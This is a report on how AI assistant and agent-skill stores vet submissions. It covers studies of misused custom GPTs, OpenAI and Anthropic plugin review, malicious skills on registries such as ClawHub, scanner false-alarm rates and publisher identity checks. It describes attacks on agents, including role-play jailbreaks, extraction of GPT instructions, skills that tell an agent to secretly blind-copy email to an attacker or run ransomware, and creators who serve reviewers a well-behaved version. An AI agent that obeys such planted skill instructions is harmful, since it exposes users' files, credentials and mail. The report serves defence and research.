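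A GPT with a forbidden title doesn't always give forbidden answers either. The researchers clicked the suggested questions of 1,314 misused GPTs and recorded whether they got an answer. In conversations that used no tools, they got answers in 77% of cases for illegal activity, 59% for fraud and 46% for hate speech. In the rest, the model's own safeguards presumably blocked the answer. A store might still want to remove a GPT for advertising hate speech, even if it fails to write any.

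Shen and colleagues had much more success when they reported their findings. They sent OpenAI a list of 1,804 GPTs on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 of them were gone two weeks later. The purpose of these GPTs was stated in their listings, so OpenAI could confirm most cases at a glance, whereas checking a GPT that misbehaves only in conversation requires reading transcripts. That may partly explain the contrast with the seven removals, though the two reports may also have reached different people.

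The highest figure comes from *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, in which Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) concluded that over 95% of custom GPTs lack adequate protection. They randomly sampled GPTs from an older catalogue of the store, and 14,904 of those were still accessible. They seem to have tested fewer, since their results by category add up to about 4,650. Most of the sample fell into two groups without a proper category, and they took only 200 GPTs from each.

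Each GPT received a prepared hostile prompt for each of seven attacks. About 97% complied with a request disguised as role-play, 93% revealed their instructions and 91% wrote a phishing email. Only 6% adopted a persona that claims to ignore all rules. Fewer than 1% resisted all seven attacks.

This tests how well a GPT resists a hostile user. The researchers use "exploitable" and "malicious" interchangeably, but the two are very different for a store. A GPT that reveals its instructions mainly harms its creator, whose work others can then copy. If a fraudster gets a recipe assistant to write a phishing email, the assistant's creator may still be entirely honest.

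| Study | GPTs examined | What counted as a failure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 755,297 from across the store | The listing openly offers a forbidden use | 0.27% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 782 found by searching for risky topics | At least one forbidden answer to five direct requests | 58.7% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | About 4,650 from a random sample | Too little resistance to seven hostile prompts | Over 95% |

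The document summariser that wrote an essay would pass the first test because its listing is harmless. It failed the second and would very probably fail the third. All three figures can be right because they measure different things.

They also call for different responses. A store can reject the 0.27% outright, and two people managed to read all the candidates. But rejecting every assistant that is weak against hostile prompts would remove 95% of the catalogue, so that weakness is mostly a problem for the company that trains the model. Ogundoyin and colleagues would give creators more of the responsibility, because the plain models resisted most of their attacks. GPT-4o, for example, failed only against role-play. But they report a single pass or fail for each plain model and attack, while Rodriguez and colleagues compared 688 matched sets of prompts and found little difference between plain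 and customised models. The larger comparison is stronger evidence, although it used direct requests, and customisation may weaken a model more against tricks.

### OpenAI's review of new plugins

The plugins that are replacing custom GPTs go through a more demanding review. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the creator uploads the package, and the company's software checks the listing and scans any skills. If there is an MCP server, the software also connects to it and examines its tools. Some faults, such as a failed connection, block the submission, while others go to the human reviewers with the plugin.

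OpenAI's *Plugin submission errors* requires the creator of a plugin with an MCP server to supply exactly five positive test cases and three negative ones. A positive case gives a user's prompt, the tools that should run and the expected result. A negative case gives a request that the plugin should not carry out, the reason, and the refusal or other safe response that the reviewer should see. The creator must also provide a test account that contains sample data and works immediately, without codes sent by email or text message. The submission also includes a video of the plugin in use and attestations in which the creator confirms compliance with OpenAI's policies.

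OpenAI illustrates the test cases with an imaginary plugin for searching notes. In one positive case, the user asks for notes about a project that doesn't exist, and the plugin should report that it found none. In the negative cases, the user asks it to transfer $100, delete all the notes, or show notes from a workspace the user can't access. All eight cases test whether the plugin does its job and nothing beyond it. None of them includes a request that OpenAI's usage policies forbid, such as one for a message impersonating a bank.

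Reviewers can at least see everything a plugin can do. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require a separate tool for each operation and ban general-purpose tools that could perform operations the creator hasn't individually exposed for review. Without this rule, a creator could submit one tool called "run command" and decide after the review which commands it would run.

Plugins that contain only skills need no test cases, and OpenAI tells their creators to leave the review section out of the package. This gap matters because a custom GPT's instructions become a skill when the creator converts the GPT. A GPT that was little more than instructions can therefore return to the directory without its creator submitting any test conversations. OpenAI's reviewers may still try out such plugins, but its documentation doesn't describe any tests for them beyond the automated scans.

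### Anthropic lists first and tests some connectors later

Anthropic's directory lists plugins and MCP servers, which it calls connectors. According to Anthropic's submission guide, a connector's creator must confirm that they have run every tool and must accept seven policy statements on matters such as prompt injection and the collection of conversation data. Anthropic then scans the submission automatically and, by default, lists it with the label "Community".

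If a connector appears highly useful, Anthropic may later select it for a "Verified" review, in which human reviewers try each tool. Reviewers ask for access to a test account only at that stage. Anthropic's written directory policy seems stricter, since it requires every developer to provide a test account with sample data and at least three working example prompts. It doesn't require examples of requests that the software should refuse.

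There is a case for focusing full reviews on the most useful listings because, as with Chrome extensions, a few popular items can cause most of the harm. But a connector with only a few hundred users could also do serious damage if it reads their bank statements, and it might never attract enough interest for a full review. The Community and Verified labels don't limit what a connector can do, since its tools run the same way under either label.

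Plugins get more human attention. According to Anthropic's guide for plugin creators, each version has to pass validation and a security scan, and by default an Anthropic reviewer then publishes it. Certain findings hold a version back until a reviewer has read it. This is still mainly an inspection of files, and the guide doesn't mention test conversations. On its plugin page, Anthropic describes the standard check as "basic automated review" and warns users that what it can review is limited. Plugins with an "Anthropic Verified" badge have had a further review for quality and safety.

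OpenAI collects evidence of how a plugin with an MCP server behaves before listing it, while Anthropic can list a connector based on a scan and the creator's assurances. Neither company's published procedure requires a test conversation for plugins made only of skills.

### What the creator's own tests miss

Tests written by the creator are good at showing whether a product works, because the creator knows what a correct answer looks like and a reviewer with a few minutes per item doesn't. Five positive test cases should catch many of the crashes and inaccurate descriptions that often lead Apple to reject apps.

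Test cases submitted by the creator are much less likely to reveal harmful behaviour, even if the creator is honest, because people test for the problems they have thought of. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a cybersecurity GPT that gave practical help with monitoring tools when the request mentioned a legitimate purpose such as network administration. It refused when the request stated that the person being monitored had not consented, but helped again when the researchers left out any mention of consent. A conscientious creator would probably have submitted the request that stated the lack of consent as a negative test case, and the GPT would have passed.

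Three negative cases are also very few for a system whose answers vary. If a plugin wrongly complies 5% of the time, and its answers are independent, it will pass three tests, each run once, in 86% of reviews. Running each test twenty times would expose the problem in about 95% of reviews. The extra runs need computing time and a test account that can handle the traffic, but no further work from the creator.

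A dishonest creator can also tell when an assistant is being reviewed, because the reviewer signs in with an account that the creator supplied and the creator runs the MCP server that receives the requests. The creator can program the server to behave well for that account and differently for everyone else. This is easier than hiding bad behaviour in a browser extension, whose developer has to guess when it is being observed. A store could avoid this by testing with accounts that the creator doesn't know about, which is easy if anyone can sign up but difficult if the service is only for, say, customers of one bank.

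The creator of a test account also has no reason to include a prompt injection in its sample data. A reviewer could plant a hostile instruction in one of the sample notes and see whether the assistant follows it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists such a test among its published requirements.

Stores could close much of this gap by writing their own prompts and keeping them secret. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 on writing prompts for 782 GPTs and judging the answers, or about 1.3 cents per GPT. They estimated that a five-minute human review would cost about $1.25 in wages. At 1.3 cents each, testing the roughly 159,000 GPTs that were active in early 2024, by one estimate, would have cost around $2,000. This excludes the cost of generating the answers, but a store that runs the model itself can generate them without the message limits that delayed the researchers.

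Testing also poses problems besides cost. Rodriguez and colleagues checked their judge only on rules they understood, and they say that medical, financial or legal assistants would need experts in those fields. An answer about a drug dose can sound careful and still be wrong, and a judge that can't recognise the error will let it through. Assistants that can act on the world are also hard to test, because one asked to send an email during a test may really send it. The researchers couldn't agree among themselves about deceptive prompts, so a store that wanted to reject assistants for falling for them would first have to write rules clear enough for its staff to apply consistently.

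## Scanning skills and tools for malicious content

A store that lists a skill without testing it in conversation relies heavily on an automated scan of the skill's files. The community registries that serve other agents depend on scanning even more, yet some don't scan at all. Anyone can download the skills in these registries, so outside researchers have scanned them too, sometimes more than 100,000 at a time.

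### Why a text file can do damage

A skill can harm its user through the instructions the agent follows or the scripts it runs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent typically gives a skill's text the same authority as its system prompt, so it has little reason to question what a stranger wrote there.

The scripts run with the agent's permissions, which on a personal computer are often the user's own unless the agent runs skills in an isolated environment. With those permissions, a script can read the user's files, connect to the internet and install programs. The model receives only the script's output, not its code. In December 2025, security researchers demonstrated the danger with a skill advertised as a GIF converter. It installed ransomware, which locks the victim's files and demands payment, while returning a harmless-looking result to the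 agent.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar skills found in public registries. One was a calculator whose script gave a stranger remote control of the computer. Another, for handling email, told the agent to blind-copy messages to an attacker's address without asking or telling the user. A person would refuse that instruction, but an agent may follow it. The researchers recorded 632 separate problems in malicious skills, with 84% in SKILL.md and 8.5% in executable code. A scanner therefore has to understand the instructions as well as the scripts.

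### Registries that list first

In January 2026, skills.rest and SkillsMP, two of the largest skill catalogues, gathered skills automatically from the code-hosting site GitHub without vetting them. According to Li and colleagues, users typically install MCP servers straight from the makers' code repositories, and nobody has to review the servers first.

Users upload skills directly to ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. When attackers first targeted it on a large scale, it accepted skills from any account more than a week old. On 1 February 2026 the firm Koi Security reviewed all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. One campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc, accounted for 335 of them.

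ClawHub began scanning that month, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. It uses VirusTotal, the service that recognised very few of the malicious browser extensions in the 2025 study. ClawHub computes a fingerprint of the skill's files and checks whether VirusTotal has already analysed an identical package. If it hasn't, ClawHub uploads the whole package, and a language model summarises what its instructions and scripts do. ClawHub automatically approves skills that the model classifies as benign, blocks downloads of those classified as malicious, and keeps suspicious ones available with a warning. It also rescans every active skill daily, in case one has turned malicious since its approval.

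This procedure doesn't require a person to look at a skill before users can install it. OpenClaw calls the scan "not a silver bullet" and warns that harmful instructions in ordinary language won't match any virus signature.

Among other registries, Skills.sh uses scanners from three security companies and Skills Directory advertises security checks, according to *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

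### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP in January 2026 and searched them for malicious ones in stages, starting with the test that used the fewest resources.

The first stage was static analysis, in which software searched the instructions and scripts for 14 patterns typical of attacks, such as collecting passwords or downloading a program and immediately running it. A language model helped search the instructions, because fixed search terms can't cover every way of wording a harmful request. This stage flagged 4,287 skills, but only 3.7% of them turned out to be malicious. Many harmless skills match the same patterns. For example, a skill that posts to a user's calendar needs the calendar's password.

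In the second stage, the researchers ran all 4,287 skills on isolated test systems. They planted fake passwords, used each skill three to five times with different requests, and recorded which files it opened and which servers it contacted. Such testing can distinguish a skill that logs in with a password from one that sends it to a stranger. Of the skills tested, 762 did at least one suspicious thing, and about 21% of those 762 were malicious.

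Two researchers then independently reviewed all 762, comparing each skill's description with its code and recorded behaviour. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both thought it was at least probably malicious, which left 157. Most of the 605 they rejected were legitimate tools for sensitive jobs, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's own defences. Scanners have trouble with these because they do handle passwords or probe for weaknesses. The registries eventually removed all 157 malicious skills, more than half of which came from one actor.

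The 157 are 0.16% of the collection, but this is a minimum. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills they hadn't confirmed and judged 1.9% to be attacks they had missed. If the rest of the 4,130 were similar, they missed about 80 in total. Most of the sample (93%) contained triggers that hadn't gone off during the one-minute test, though it is unclear how many would have done harm. The estimate of 80 also leaves out any malicious skills among the 94,093 that matched no pattern in the first stage.

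The undercount may be considerable. Wang and colleagues ran the published version of this system on 100 other malicious skills, and it caught nine. It also recognised only six of the 57 skills they could still download from the original 157. They add that Liu and colleagues designed it for a survey rather than as a finished detector, which may explain part of the poor result.

### Why the counts differ

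A later survey by Wang and colleagues used a different method. Their detector lists the sensitive operations in a skill's files and traces how data moves between them, such as whether a password that one file reads ends up in a message that another sends. A language model then judges whether the whole sequence makes sense for the skill's purpose. The researchers scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries. The detector flagged 620, and the researchers confirmed 400 of those by hand.

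*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a scan designed to be cheap enough to run on a whole marketplace. A small language model processes each skill, and the system measures which passages most strongly attract the model's attention as instructions. A larger model then evaluates only the five highest-ranked passages. Scanning 134,934 skills this way cost about $34, compared with $76 for running the larger model on everything. The researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious.

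Snyk, a security company that sells scanners, published an earlier count for ClawHub in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026). Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills among the 3,984 that ClawHub had hosted by 3 February. Eight were still available when the report was published.

| Source | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
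|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, as reported by VPN Central | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 12% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 on ClawHub | 76 | 1.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 from seven registries | 400 | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from two registries | 157 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 from three registries | 131 | 0.10% |

The first two counts covered the same store within days of each other, but one is more than four times the other. Snyk's scanner found critical problems in 534 skills, and its staff didn't have time to review every flagged skill, so the 76 are the cases they had confirmed so far.

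Counts of malicious skills also depend heavily on how researchers treat copies. Snyk counted a malicious skill again whenever someone republished it under a new name. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 malicious skills from ClawHub's archive while building a test set, but only 100 were left after they removed duplicates.

A few large campaigns produce most of these copies. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 703 real malicious skills from ClawHub and found that two accounts had published 81% of them. About 87% of the 703 delivered malware, usually by presenting it as a program the user had to install before the skill would work. Only 12 were designed to change the agent's goals, identity or rules. A survey's count of malicious skills in a registry can therefore rise or fall by hundreds depending on whether it detects one prolific attacker's uploads.

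The skills in even a single campaign are hard to count while it is under way. Koi attributed 335 skills to ClawHavoc on 1 February, and Li and colleagues put the number at 1,184 or more. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cisco's figure in March was over 800, or about 20% of ClawHub. That percentage implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, but ClawHub had more than 30,000 by March, so the percentage is probably from an earlier date.

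Researchers also disagree about what is malicious. Etteib and colleagues reviewed 359 flagged skills and classed 131 as malicious, 80 as security tools that could serve good or bad purposes, and 27 as false alarms. The two reviewers couldn't agree on the other 121. The reported precision of 83% is based only on the malicious skills and the false alarms, and confirmed malicious skills made up just 36% of all those reviewed. Their method also focuses on instructions and mostly doesn't cover malicious scripts, so it would miss some of what Liu and colleagues were looking for.

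Some larger figures include carelessly written skills as well as malicious ones. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reports that Snyk found 283 skills with flaws that exposed passwords and similar secrets. Wang and colleagues cite Snyk for 1,467 "malicious payloads", but Snyk's technical report gives 1,467 as the number of skills with security issues, many of them presumably unintentional.

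### When malicious skills are rare

Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 0.16% of them are malicious, the share in Liu and colleagues' collection. That makes 160 malicious skills and 99,840 harmless ones. A scanner that detects 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones will flag 152 malicious skills and about 1,997 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged skills that are malicious, is only about 7%.

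In general, if *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is very small, precision depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, *f*. Raising the detection rate in the example to 100% would add eight correct flags, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove about 1,000 wrong ones.

The same scanner would have looked excellent on ClawHub in early February, when 12% of skills were malicious. Per 100,000 skills, it would have flagged 11,400 malicious ones and 1,760 harmless ones, so 87% of its flags would have been right. A store that chose its scanner during an attack could find that a much smaller share of its flags are right afterwards, when malicious skills are rarer.

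Real scanners often raise more false alarms than the one in the example. Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and on the 4,000 most downloaded ClawHub skills, which they treated as harmless. They generated most of the malicious skills themselves, to cover kinds of attack that are rare in practice, and checked that each one worked. The last two columns of the table are calculated by applying their results for five of the scanners to the registry of 100,000.

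| Scanner | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged | Expected flags | Of which right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | about 130 | 35 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | about 2,100 | 46 |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | about 15,600 | 139 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | about 23,500 | 157 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | about 36,700 | 148 |

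The scanners using language models find most of the malicious skills but also flag harmless ones that install programs or ask for passwords. Those that rely on known signs of malware usually pass harmless skills but miss most attacks. Snyk had reported that its critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of its own confirmed cases and raised no false alarms on 100 popular skills, but its scanner did much worse on this larger, more varied test.

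The false-alarm rates in the table come from tests on popular skills, which tend to do more than the average skill, so they may be too high for an average skill. Wang and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 5% of the popular skills in its laboratory test. At that rate it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms in the full scan, but it raised 220, or roughly 0.15% of the skills scanned. Its precision still fell from 95% in the laboratory, where half the skills were malicious, to 65% in the full scan.

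The detector was also more precise on ClawHub, where 230 of its 252 flags were correct, than on Skills Directory, where 25 of 97 were. Confirmed malicious skills were about eight times as common on ClawHub, which accounts for much of the difference.

Newer detectors do somewhat better. Ou and colleagues' system, which uses small language models that a store could run on its own computers, reached an F1 score of 0.905 on Guo and colleagues' benchmark, compared with a best score of 0.886 in the original test. It scored 0.807 on a benchmark built from Liu and colleagues' real cases. However, an F1 score on a test set with many malicious skills is a poor guide to the number of false alarms in a real registry, which a store would have to measure separately.

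### What scanning has done for ClawHub

Guo and colleagues' results suggest that ClawHub chose a reasonable scanner for the attack it faced. VirusTotal detected 88% of the 703 real malicious skills, a far higher share than in the full benchmark, because most of the real ones delivered malware. It caught 99% of the skills that delivered malware but only 3 of the 33 that stole login details directly.

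This test only approximates ClawHub's screening. The researchers used VirusTotal's combination of antivirus engines, while ClawHub acts on the verdict of VirusTotal's language model, which may detect more. VirusTotal's very low false-alarm rate is also biased downward, because all 4,000 harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening.

Malicious skills have continued to get through. Wang and colleagues confirmed 230 on ClawHub, 0.6% of the about 38,000 skills they scanned there, when ClawHub was already using VirusTotal. Some of the 230 may date from before ClawHub began using VirusTotal, and ClawHub may have attached warnings to others. Wang and colleagues also found 32 on Skills.sh and Skills Directory. Etteib and colleagues confirmed 48 among about 30,000 ClawHub skills.

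Both shares are far below the 12% found in early February. The decline may be smaller than it looks because the surveys used different methods. The registry had also grown more than tenfold, which would reduce the share even if ClawHub had removed nothing.

### What this means for human reviewers

If a reviewer needs 20 minutes per flag, the 2,150 flags in the earlier example would take about 720 hours, or 18 weeks of full-time work. Reviewers would spend nearly five hours for each malicious skill they found. But a store has to clear that backlog only once. Guo and colleagues report that daily submissions on major platforms had risen to more than 500. The same scanner would flag about 11 of those a day, which one person could review. At the Sentry scanner's false-alarm rate, there would be nearly 120 flags a day, enough work for about five people.

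A second automated stage can reduce the load much further. Suppose it flags 90% of the malicious skills that reach it and clears 90% of the harmless ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first scanner. Reviewers would then receive about 340 flagged skills, 137 of them malicious, and could finish in three weeks. However, 23 malicious skills would go undetected instead of eight. The stages in Liu and colleagues' survey similarly raised the share of malicious skills from 0.16% to 3.7% and then 21% before anyone began reading.

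A store could also run two scanners and act only when both flag a skill, but it would miss many malicious skills. Etteib and colleagues compared their method with having the same model read each skill in full. Only 3 of the 27 false alarms came from skills that both methods flagged, but the methods agreed on only 59 of the 131 malicious skills. They also both flagged 71 skills that were security tools or disputed cases, so automatically blocking every skill flagged by both would remove some legitimate security tools.

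The store also has to decide what happens to a flagged skill while it awaits review. ClawHub leaves suspicious skills available with a warning. If only 7% of warnings are justified, users will probably learn to ignore them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend holding back every skill with a critical finding until someone has reviewed it. This protects users better, but Snyk's scanner reported such findings in 13% of ClawHub's skills, so many honest creators would have to wait. A store could reasonably hold back flagged skills that are new, since they have no users yet, and leave established ones up with a warning.

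Human reviewers also make mistakes, but they seem to do better when they can see what a skill did. Liu and colleagues' reviewers had a record of each skill's behaviour and agreed in 94.5% of cases. The reviewers who worked with Etteib read each skill's files, and a third of their cases remained in dispute. The two groups reviewed different skills, so they aren't directly comparable, but test runs would probably be worthwhile even if they only helped reviewers decide.

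When reviewers can't keep up, it is sensible to start with the skills and tools that have the most users. Li and colleagues cite a July 2026 campaign that collected login details from software developers' computers and reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone stopped it. Attackers sometimes inflate download counts to make a skill look trustworthy, but if the review queue is sorted by downloads, this would only get the skill reviewed sooner.

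## Checking who publishes and catching copies

Removing a malicious skill achieves little if its creator can upload it again the next day under another name. Two accounts published most of the malicious ClawHub skills in Guo and colleagues' collection, so closing those accounts early would have prevented most of the uploads if their owners couldn't open new ones. Stores try to make it harder to return by checking creators' identities. They can also compare new submissions with old ones, which may reveal a returning product even when its creator uses a new name.

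### What an identity check proves

An identity check makes it harder for a banned publisher to return, and it gives a cheated user or the police somebody to pursue. Some laws also require stores to identify traders. The check doesn't show whether a product is safe.

A registration fee is the simplest check. It discourages people from opening hundreds of accounts, but one account can hold many products. If a store charged $25 and an attacker published 85 skills before being banned, the fee would be about 30 cents per skill. Payment details help a little more, because the store can refuse a card used on a banned account. The attacker then needs another card, which may be stolen.

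A store can also ask for proof that the creator controls a website, for example by having them add a code to the site's settings. This works well against brand imitation, because an impostor who registers an address resembling a bank's still can't edit the bank's own site. The store learns little about who the creator is, since anyone can buy a new address for a few dollars.

Proof of legal identity, such as a passport or a company registration, lets the store ban a person or firm instead of an account. Getting around this check usually means borrowing someone else's identity or buying an account that has already passed it. Attackers can also break into an honest creator's account. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a registry of AI agents, points out that hijacked accounts already damage trust in ordinary software registries.

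Apple terminated 193,035 developer accounts in 2025, all but 333 of them for fraud. That is about 0.3% of its 60.6 million registered developers. Owners appealed 10,127 terminations, and Apple restored 499 accounts. Someone who had 50 accounts terminated would be counted 50 times, so a high total could mean that Apple is good at catching fraudsters or that the same fraudsters keep coming back.

### Android's identity requirement

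Google is extending identity checks to developers of apps that it doesn't distribute. Android users have long been able to sideload apps, meaning install them from other stores or websites. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, explained that Google had found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play, and wanted to stop attackers from hiding their identities. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to anonymity, because Google Play also screens apps.

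Developers have to verify their identity and register each app. According to Google's *Elevating Android security to keep it open and safe*, an organisation must supply a D-U-N-S number (a widely used business identifier) and verify its website, and developers may have to upload government ID. To register an app, the developer provides a copy signed with their private key, a secret code only the real developer should have. An impostor without the key can't register somebody else's app.

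Android's developer verification requirement took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand for apps from seven participating stores. Google will extend it to all countries from January 2027, starting with those stores and adding every other source over several months (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs.

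The strongest objections come from open-source projects. F-Droid, a catalogue run by volunteers, checks published source code, compiles it and signs the resulting app with its own key. This doesn't fit Google's scheme, according to *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer* (It's FOSS), because F-Droid won't force volunteers to register with Google, and if it registered their apps itself, it would be claiming ownership of other people's work. Android Authority reported F-Droid's warning that the rule would end the project in its present form. *NewPipe, other open-source apps are preparing users for Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the developers of NewPipe, a popular app for watching YouTube without advertisements, refuse to register and have begun telling users how to get around the restrictions.

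Keep Android Open, a campaign against the scheme, objects to the fee, the government ID and needing Google's approval to share an app even with friends. Google has partly addressed this last complaint. Since August, students and hobbyists have been able to open accounts without a fee or government ID, and Google has raised the limit on sharing from 20 devices to 50. Fifty devices are enough for a family or a school class, but the changes don't help an anonymous volunteer whose app has 10,000 users.

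Google still lets users install unregistered apps if they accept the risk. They must change a setting, confirm who they are, restart the phone and wait 24 hours (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The wait is meant to disrupt scams in which a caller pressures the victim into installing something at once. People who install apps from a computer using Android's developer tools don't have to wait. In an earlier Android Authority poll, 82% of respondents called this approach overkill or said it made Android less open, though readers of a site for Android enthusiasts aren't typical users.

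The 99% figure counts installs, so it could understate the scheme's burden on developers. A few popular apps make up a large part of all installs, and the remaining 1% could include a great many small developers. It is too early to know whether the rule has reduced malware in the first four countries.

### What the Chrome Web Store let back in

A store can recognise a returning product without knowing who made it. In *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) examined how often extensions in the Chrome Web Store resembled ones Google had taken down. They collected 366,617 extensions between March 2020 and March 2024, along with Google's labels, which distinguish between takedowns for malware, takedowns for policy violations and withdrawals by the developer.

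The tool SimExt compares what extensions do. It lists the settings and permissions that each extension declares and the browser functions that its code calls, such as opening a tab or storing data. It finds these calls by reading the code and by running it for a few seconds in a stripped-down imitation of a browser. It ignores the name, description and author, which a copier can change in seconds.

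SimExt then writes these features out as text, which a small language model turns into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Extensions with similar features get similar numbers, so a clustering program can group them. SimExt doesn't learn from examples of malware, so reviewers can compare new submissions with a removed extension straight away, and the system needs no retraining when attackers change their methods, unlike the classifiers that Rosenzweig and colleagues tested.

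The researchers tested SimExt on 110 pairs of extensions they had judged similar and 110 they had judged different. It correctly grouped 88 of the similar pairs and wrongly grouped 15 of the different ones, an accuracy of 83.2%. That is good enough to flag possible copies for a reviewer, but not to reject anything automatically.

They then looked for groups in which Google had taken down at least one extension, and treated every other member as a probable violation. They found 6,444 such groups, containing 100,957 extensions. Google had taken down 72,699 of these and developers had withdrawn 11,237, which left 17,021 in the store. Of all the extensions in these groups, 86% were close copies published after the earliest one that Google took down.

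Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that treating resemblance as a violation is a strong assumption. They reviewed 180 of the extensions by hand, confirmed that each broke a rule and reported them to Google. But one group consisted of 878 apps that only open a website on a public display screen, 717 of which were still in the store. The researchers couldn't say whether these apps broke any rule, so the true number of violations still in the store may be well below 17,021.

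The 86% also depends on how the paper counts. The groups average about 16 members, so most members will be later than the earliest one. The paper doesn't specify whether "later" means after Google removed the first extension or just after that extension appeared. Comparing uploads with removed extensions could have stopped only the copies uploaded after the removal. Google took a median of 282 days to remove malware and 743 days to remove extensions that violated policy, so many copies may have arrived while the first was still in the store.

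Most of the copying was spam. In the 65 largest groups, 83% of the extensions replaced the browser's new-tab page with wallpaper on a theme such as a film or a football player. Google banned large sets of near-identical extensions in 2021 and has removed almost all of these. Some could still do harm, because an extension that controls the new-tab page can track a user's browsing habits.

The study also suggests that account bans have limited effect. Google's policy is to suspend developers who repeatedly break the rules. Of 6,156 publishers with more than one extension taken down, 663 still had a suspect extension in the store. Suspending all 663 would have removed only 1,896 of the 17,021 suspect extensions, or 11%. Some of the others may have come from the same people using different accounts. Google might be able to tell from payment records, but outside researchers can't.

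A store should therefore compare every submission, from any publisher, with everything the store has removed. A human should review any match, because attackers also copy honest products. Fake versions of MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, reuse its code, so automatically removing everything that resembles a fake would remove the real wallet too.

Apple seems to stop most copies before publication. In 2025 it rejected hundreds of thousands of submissions for copying, spam or misleading users, but removed only 279 published apps as copycats. The number of removals could also be low because Apple seldom looks for copies among apps it has already approved.

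### Copies among skills

Malicious skills are also mostly copies, as the duplicates in ClawHub's archive showed. In the collection that Liu and colleagues examined, one actor produced 85 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills (54.1%). Each of the 85 imitated a different brand, across 15 industries including banking and healthcare.

The attacker had made all 85 skills from one template, adapting the visible parts to each brand and leaving most of the hidden manipulation unchanged. The skills shared 26 identical lines. Some of these lines assured users that their login details were never sent anywhere, while the skill downloaded and ran a program from the attacker's server. Once a reviewer had identified one skill, a simple text search for any of the shared lines would have found the other 84.

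An attacker who expects such a search can easily defeat it. A language model can reword 26 lines in 85 ways within minutes. Rewriting code is getting easier too, but an extension that records browsing still has to call the browser functions that reveal which pages the user visits, and SimExt compares those calls. Some skills also have features that rewording doesn't change, such as the server they contact. In Liu and colleagues' data, 83 of the 85 template skills both collected login details and ran a script from elsewhere, compared with 5 of the 72 other malicious skills. That comparison doesn't include harmless skills, so it can't show how many false alarms checking for this combination would cause.

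An assistant that consists only of instructions gives a store much less to compare. SimExt had the same problem with extensions that declared almost nothing. It grouped about 1,300 of them together, from advertising links to simple calculators, because they had too few features to tell apart. A store could ask a new assistant and a removed one the same questions and compare their answers. But two honest maths tutors built on the same model would also give similar answers, so this would work best with questions about whatever got the earlier assistant removed.

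Comparing submissions with removed items also misses copies of good products. Liu and colleagues found a nearly exact copy of a legitimate skill for making PowerPoint presentations. The copy added three lines to the original 484, which instructed the agent to run a "backup" script that silently uploaded the user's files to the attacker's server. The original was harmless, so no store would have had it on a list of removed items. A comparison with current listings would have shown a 98.3% match, and the reviewer would have had to read only the three added lines.

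### OpenAI's publisher checks and the open registries

OpenAI accepts plugins only from verified individuals or organisations. Creators confirm their identity in OpenAI's developer dashboard settings, and anyone publishing for a business must also confirm their affiliation with it. Creators must also give users a support contact. OpenAI bans impersonation and copycat designs, and it won't approve a plugin that is mainly an unofficial connector to another company's service. This last rule is probably the most useful against the kind of imitation Liu and colleagues found, because a reviewer can check whether the brand in the listing belongs to the business the creator verified.

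Open registries require much less of publishers. Pautsch and colleagues note that npm and PyPI, which distribute JavaScript and Python code, let almost anyone publish after light checks. ClawHub's early rule that accounts be at least a week old does little to stop an attacker who opens several in advance. Catalogues that copy skills from GitHub can delist a skill, but they may have no account to close because its author may never have signed up with them.

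Pautsch and colleagues propose stronger checks that still let anyone publish. Publishers would sign the file that describes their agent, and the registry would verify who controls each namespace, a reserved part of an agent's name. Only the holder of "examplebank" could then publish "examplebank/payments". A signature shows that two releases came from the same publisher without revealing who that is, so an anonymous creator could build up a reputation. But a banned creator can make a new key for free, and a victim still can't identify anyone to sue.

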